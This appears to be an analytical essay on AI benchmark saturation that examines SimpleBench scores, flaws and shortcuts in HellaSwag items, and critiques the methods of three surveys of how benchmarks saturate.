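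In the autumn of 2024, OpenAI's o1-preview scored 41.7% on SimpleBench, against 83.7% for people. The best model in Epoch AI's data scored 62% in June 2025, and Gemini 3 Pro reached 76.4% that November. Tabbit's *SimpleBench* (2026) page reproduces a copy of the leaderboard from 8 September 2026, on which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the top score, 86.6%. GPT-6 Astra Pro scored 86.5% and GPT-6 Astra 83.6%.

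The date when a model first passed the human baseline on SimpleBench is less certain than it looks from the scores. The baseline comes from nine people who answered 25 questions each. Those 225 answers give a standard error of about 2.5 points, even before allowing for differences between the nine, and Claude Fable 5.1 leads by 2.9 points. The baseline is also an average of individuals, which is easier to beat than the majority votes used for HellaSwag and WinoGrande. If it were a majority vote of five people, models might well still score below it.

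The scores don't show the speed-up that Epoch AI found elsewhere. The best result rose by about 35 points in the 14 months to November 2025 and by 10 points over the next ten months. Progress normally slows somewhat near the top of a test, but the second period is still slower than the first on the S-shaped curve of Ho and colleagues, which accounts for this. A few leaderboard scores aren't enough to establish whether progress has sped up, and faulty items may be holding the highest scores down.

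*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) collected 544 prompts that people find easy. When the benchmark came out, the top five models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, which left little gap to measure. The paper created more room for improvement by making the scoring stricter, without adding harder questions. When a model had to succeed consistently across repeated attempts and closely related prompts, the same five averaged 85.8%. Most of the remaining errors involved reading images.

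### Errors in HellaSwag items

The date when models reach human level on a benchmark also depends on whether its questions are sound. In *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues (2025) used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to examine all 10,042 questions in HellaSwag's validation set, which developers normally use for testing. On a sample of these judgements, the model agreed with two sets of human annotators about as well as people agreed with each other.

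| Problem | Share of questions |
|---|---|
| Wrong endings contain implausible text | 85.1% |
| Wrong endings contain grammar errors or typos | 68.6% |
| Scene contains grammar errors or typos | 30.9% |
| Correct ending contains grammar errors or typos | 24.1% |
| More than one ending is correct | 8.0% |
| Official answer isn't the best one | 1.1% |

The errors in the last two rows limit how high a model can score through common sense. Suppose a perfect reasoner has to guess between two equally good endings on 8% of the questions, and so loses 4 points. On another 1.1%, it picks the better ending but the answer key has a different one. It would then score about 95%, slightly below the human baseline of 95.6%. This estimate is rough, since the error rates come from a language model and the people who set the baseline saw a different sample. Still, it suggests that the last point or two before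 human level, which often take longest to gain, depend more on guessing the answer key than on common sense.

Other flaws instead make models reach human level sooner. When Chizhov and colleagues removed the scene from each question or replaced it with filler text, about 68% of model predictions stayed the same. Qwen 2.5 32B chose the right ending for 92% of questions with the scene and 70% without it (chance is 25%). All ten models in one comparison could answer 18% of the questions without seeing the scene. The length of the endings also gave a clue. The small model Llama 3.2 1B was right 72% of the time when the correct ending was the longest and 59% otherwise.

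Chizhov and colleagues attribute this to flaws in the benchmark, not only to models having seen the questions in training. That seems right for endings such as one that recommends "vinyl, vinyl, vinyl, or vinyl seats" for a car, which anyone could reject. It is less clearly right for endings that are grammatical but absurd, because recognizing that something could never happen takes some common sense, even without a scene. The 70% is therefore an upper limit on how much of Qwen's score came from shortcuts. Because the human baseline is so close to the highest score the answer key allows, even a small contribution from shortcuts could move the date when models reached human level on HellaSwag by a year or more.

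## Surveys of many benchmarks at once

Dated intervals exist for only a handful of benchmarks, and the best-known charts show hand-picked ones. Surveys collect scores on dozens or thousands of benchmarks, so they depend less on a few famous cases. But nobody has a sound human baseline for thousands of tests, so researchers who run these surveys define saturation by the scores alone. One survey looks for plateaus, another uses a fixed threshold of 80%, and a third measures how far benchmarks have lost the ability to tell models apart.

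### The shapes of score curves

Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022), in *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*, covered 3,765 benchmarks, of which 1,318 test language processing and 2,447 computer vision. They took the scores from Papers With Code, a public website that listed results benchmark by benchmark. For each benchmark they followed the state of the art (SOTA), the best score reported up to a given date, and expressed each new record as a relative improvement:

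*r*ᵢ = (*R*ᵢ − *R*ᵢ₋₁) / (*M* − *A*)

Here *R*ᵢ is the new record, *R*ᵢ₋₁ the previous one, *A* the first reported score and *M* the last record. The table applies the formula to an invented benchmark, first with records that end at 90%, then with one more result added.

| Record | Score (%) | *r* if 90% is the last record | *r* if a later system scores 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | (starting point) | (starting point) |
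| 2 | 75 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| 3 | 84 | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| 4 | 90 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| 5 | 99 | – | 0.23 |

The improvements always add up to 1, because the scale ends at the last reported score. A benchmark whose record stops at 50% therefore looks as complete as one whose record stops at 99%. Ott and colleagues would have preferred a floor and a ceiling worked out by hand for every benchmark, but most benchmarks lack these data.

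To find typical patterns, they took the 1,079 score curves that had at least five records spread over at least a year. These came from 654 benchmarks, some with several metrics. They then sorted the curves by shape using a self-organizing map, a type of neural network that groups similar items.

| Shape | Curves | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Steady growth | 460 | 43% |
| Early plateau | 378 | 35% |
| Long flat stretch, then a late burst | 241 | 22% |

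About a third of the curves therefore flattened early, but not all of those benchmarks were necessarily saturated. Ott and colleagues write that a plateau may mean that scores have reached the highest level the benchmark allows, that technical progress has stalled, or that researchers have lost interest. Loss of interest is plausible because about half of the 3,765 benchmarks had results from fewer than three points in time. One new record can also turn an early plateau into a late burst, so some of the 378 curves would probably have a different shape today.

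The clusters also don't show how fast benchmarks saturated, because Ott and colleagues rescaled each curve to run from 0 to 1 and resampled it to a common length. A benchmark that flattened six months into a one-year record therefore looks the same as one that flattened three years into a six-year record.

They nevertheless conclude that many benchmarks quickly trend towards stagnation or saturation, and that this was "especially marked in the recent past". The main text gives no average time to saturation, so it is hard to tell how fast benchmarks saturated or how much that had changed. Their evidence is mostly maps of activity over time. On the language map, large relative improvements cluster around 2018 and 2019, and from 2019 many benchmarks had no new records. This could reflect a single burst of progress that came with BERT rather than a lasting trend, but the scores end in mid-2021,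 which is too early to tell.

The rule for including curves probably excludes some of the fastest cases, because a benchmark that was solved within months and then abandoned would have too short a history to enter the clusters. Papers With Code also seems to have captured only about a third of SOTA results. Ott and colleagues drew 20 datasets at random and found 7,595 papers that introduced or cited them. They read 365 of the citing papers, and 14 reported a new SOTA result. At that rate, the full set would contain about 291 such papers, while Papers With Code had 95.

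The estimate is based on only 14 papers, so the true coverage could be anywhere from about a fifth to more than half. Ott and colleagues consider coverage of a third enough for aggregate analysis. That is reasonable for counting benchmarks or comparing fields, but less so for judging the shape of a single curve. If the site missed the latest record, a curve that is still growing looks flat. Missing several intermediate records can make steady growth look like a sudden jump.

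Researchers cannot simply extend the survey to the present, because the live leaderboards on Papers With Code are gone. Ott and colleagues had urged benchmark makers to set up their leaderboards there. According to Codesota's *Papers with Code* (2026), a page on a site that aims to replace Papers With Code, Meta shut the service down in July 2025, and its address now leads to a list of trending papers on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The old data remain publicly available, as the online-learning company Coursera notes.

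### A fixed mark of 80%

Deveci and Ataman (2025), in *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking*, collected 52 benchmarks from the official reports and announcements of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google up to August 2025. They counted a benchmark as saturated once any model had scored at least 80%. By this measure, 27 benchmarks had saturated and 25 had not. Of those 25, 15 dated from 2025 and 8 from 2024. The two older ones, ActivityNet and EgoSchema, test video understanding.

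The mark is easy to apply, but its difficulty varies from test to test. At release, the best system on WinoGrande was less than one point below the mark, though still far below human performance, while the best system on HellaSwag was almost 33 points below the mark.

Deveci and Ataman see the release years as a sign of rapid saturation, writing that "nearly all benchmarks released prior to 2025 have already been surpassed". Their own figures show less saturation than this suggests. The following counts combine the percentages with the release years in their list of benchmarks.

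| Release year | Benchmarks | Reached 80% | Did not | Share that reached 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 or earlier | 18 | 16 | 2 | 89% |
| 2024 | 16 | 8 | 8 | 50% |
| 2025 | 18 | 3 | 15 | 17% |

Of the 34 benchmarks released before 2025, 24 had reached the mark, or 71%. Half of those from 2024 had not.

Because of censoring, the pattern doesn't show that saturation is speeding up either. If every benchmark took exactly 14 months to reach 80%, and releases were spread evenly over each year, then by the end of August 2025 every benchmark from 2023 or earlier would have reached the mark, along with half of those from 2024 and none from 2025. That would make 26 saturated benchmarks, against the 27 that Deveci and Ataman counted. The table would thus look almost the same without any acceleration. The 14 months is an assumption rather than an estimate of how long benchmarks last, since the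 older ones could have taken much longer and still reached 80% by 2025.

Developers' choices of benchmarks strengthen the pattern. Deveci and Ataman observe that once a company's models score highly on a benchmark, the company tends to use it less, or not at all, to evaluate later models. Companies then adopt harder tests, so unsolved benchmarks would tend to be recent even if the speed of progress never changed.

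Few commonsense and language-understanding tests remain in use, and HellaSwag is the only commonsense benchmark among the 52. Deveci and Ataman write that the three companies adopted no new benchmark in commonsense or reading comprehension after 2023, although they list ECLeKTic, a 2025 question-answering test in 12 languages, under reading comprehension. They suggest that ideas of what counts as reasoning have changed and that commercial uses have drawn attention to skills such as coding. The sample includes almost no recent commonsense tests, so it can't show how fast such tests saturate.

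### An index of lost discrimination

The survey by Akhtar and colleagues covers more of these tests. They found 190 benchmarks in 61 reports that major developers released between January 2022 and November 2025. They kept text-only benchmarks that appeared in at least five reports and had good leaderboard data, then added others, such as multilingual tests, to fill gaps. The final 60 include the commonsense benchmarks HellaSwag, WinoGrande, CommonsenseQA, PIQA (physical objects) and SIQA (social situations), as well as SuperGLUE, BoolQ and SQuAD.

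Akhtar and colleagues measure how far apart the top five systems are, compared with the error in their scores. If *s*₁ is the best score, *s*₅ the fifth-best and *n* the number of test items, the calculation is:

1. Replace *n* with an effective test size, *n*^0.5, so that 10,000 items count as 100.
2. Compute the standard error of the difference between the two scores, SE = √([*s*₁(1 − *s*₁) + *s*₅(1 − *s*₅)] / *n*^0.5).
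3. Divide the spread by this error, *R* = (*s*₁ − *s*₅)/SE.
4. Convert the result into an index from 0 to 1, *S* = exp(−*R*²).

The index *S* is 1 when the leaders' scores tie and falls towards 0 as the gap between them grows. Akhtar and colleagues call values from 0.7 to 0.9 high saturation and values of 0.9 or more very high. They found that 29 of the 60 benchmarks had high or very high saturation, including 14 with very high saturation.

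Suppose the best system scores 0.95 on a test of 10,000 items and the fifth-best scores 0.93. The effective size is 100, so the standard error is √((0.0475 + 0.0651)/100) = 0.034. The spread of 0.02 gives *R* = 0.60 and *S* = 0.70, just enough for high saturation. If all 10,000 items counted, the standard error would be a tenth as large, *R* would be 6.0, and *S* would be practically zero, meaning that the benchmark separates its leaders very well. HellaSwag's validation set has almost exactly 10,000 questions, so its classification would depend just as much on the effective size if its leaders had scores like these.

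Akhtar and colleagues shrink the test size to keep it from dominating the result. Some correction is well justified, because the usual standard error covers only the chance involved in which items are on the test, while leaderboards also differ in their prompts and scoring rules. A half-point lead on a huge test can be statistically significant and still mean little. But this argument doesn't favor the square root over other corrections, and the choice has large effects. The appendix works through five benchmarks, none of them a commonsense test. The last column below shows the same calculation with every item counted.

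| Benchmark | Items | Spread of top five (points) | Index | Index with all items counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 | 0.99 (very high) | 0.70 (high) |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.0 | 0.92 (very high) | 0.14 (low) |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 | 0.77 (high) | below 0.01 (very low) |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.7 | 0.55 (moderate) | below 0.01 (very low) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 | 0.22 (low) | below 0.01 (very low) |

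All five move to a lower category, and the number with high or very high saturation drops from three to one. The figure of 29 out of 60 would probably fall a lot too. It is best read as the number of benchmarks on which the leaders' scores are close, by a generous standard.

The index measures only how close the top scores are to each other. Akhtar and colleagues' definition of saturation also requires scores near the benchmark's limit, but they estimate that limit from the best score so far, so every benchmark meets this condition automatically. LiveBench has the highest index of the five although its top score is only about 79%, which they describe as stagnation. For the same gap between scores, the formula makes half-solved tests look more saturated than nearly solved ones, because the standard error is largest for scores near 50%. With 10,000 items, scores of 0.50 and 0.48 give an index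 of 0.92, while scores of 0.95 and 0.93 give 0.70.

### Test size, secrecy and curation

Akhtar and colleagues also ran a regression on nine kinds of benchmark property. Age and test size had the most consistent effects on saturation, which was lower for larger tests. Part of the size effect follows directly from the formula and would appear even if the leaders' scores were unrelated to test size. For example, a best score of 0.95 and a fifth-best of 0.93 give an index of 0.97 on 100 items, 0.89 on 1,000, 0.70 on 10,000 and 0.33 on 100,000. Larger tests measure small differences more precisely, which is a good reason to build them, but this part of the effect doesn't show how benchmarks age.

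Small tests, by contrast, can count as highly saturated even when the leading scores are far apart. AIME 2025, a set of 30 problems from a mathematics contest, has an effective size of about 5.5. Scores of 0.95 and 0.85 on it would give an index of 0.73, which is in the highly saturated range.

Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in saturation between 52 public benchmarks and 8 whose test answers are private. Keeping answers private could help a benchmark last, since developers can't train on them, but the researchers' conference slides list private test sets among the myths about preventing saturation. Eight benchmarks are too few to support that claim. A single benchmark changes the group's saturated share by 12.5 percentage points, so the comparison could easily miss a sizeable benefit. The finding does show that private benchmarks can saturate.

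Benchmarks written by experts had lower saturation than crowdsourced ones of comparable age, and Akhtar and colleagues cite ARC-AGI (abstract puzzles) and BIG-Bench Hard as expert-designed tests that have resisted saturation. MATH-500 is a counterexample, with expert-written problems and a saturation index of 0.92. Akhtar and colleagues caution that age may still explain part of the difference, because the crowdsourced benchmarks are older on average. The effects of crowdsourcing and age are especially hard to separate for commonsense tests, because HellaSwag, WinoGrande and CommonsenseQA all relied on crowdworkers and all date from 2018 or 2019.

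Several other apparent differences also shrank after accounting for age. English-only benchmarks were more saturated than multilingual ones, but they were also older, averaging 49 months against 33. Benchmarks with more citations were more saturated too, but the link was no longer significant after adjusting for age. Multiple-choice tests and tests with free-form answers were similar in age and showed no meaningful difference in saturation.

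### Age in a single snapshot

The share of benchmarks with high or very high saturation was 42.9% among those less than 24 months old and 54.5% among those more than 60 months old. Akhtar and colleagues report that the trend is not statistically significant. Even if the two groups had 30 benchmarks each, the most that a sample of 60 allows, the standard error would be about 13 percentage points, which is larger than the difference of 11.6 points.

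Even a stronger trend would not have shown that newer benchmarks saturate faster. Older benchmarks have had more time to saturate, so a larger share of them would be saturated even if every generation lasted equally long. A snapshot captures each generation at a different age. To detect a speed-up, researchers would have to compare generations at the same age, for example benchmarks from 2019 as they stood in 2021 with benchmarks from 2023 as they stood in 2025.

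The weak trend could mean that recent benchmarks saturate faster than older ones did at the same age, though other explanations are possible. The youngest group is perhaps a year old on average. If 43% of benchmarks saturated in their first year and the rest kept saturating at the same yearly rate, about 94% would be saturated after five years, far more than the 54.5% in the oldest group.

Selection could produce the same result. Most benchmarks entered the sample because at least five developer reports from 2022 to 2025 had used them. A 2018 test that saturated within a year had probably dropped out of such reports by 2022, so the old tests left in the sample would be the more durable ones. The short-lived SWAG, for example, is not among the 60. A benchmark can also stop counting as saturated when a new kind of system breaks the tie at the top, and a later snapshot would then treat it as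 if it had never saturated.

Akhtar and colleagues note that many old leaderboards are no longer updated and leave out recent models. The top five on an older language-understanding test may therefore be fine-tuned systems from several years ago, and their scores are weak evidence of whether the test could separate today's best models. They propose tracking leaderboards continuously in future work, which would show when each benchmark saturated, instead of only whether it was saturated on one day.
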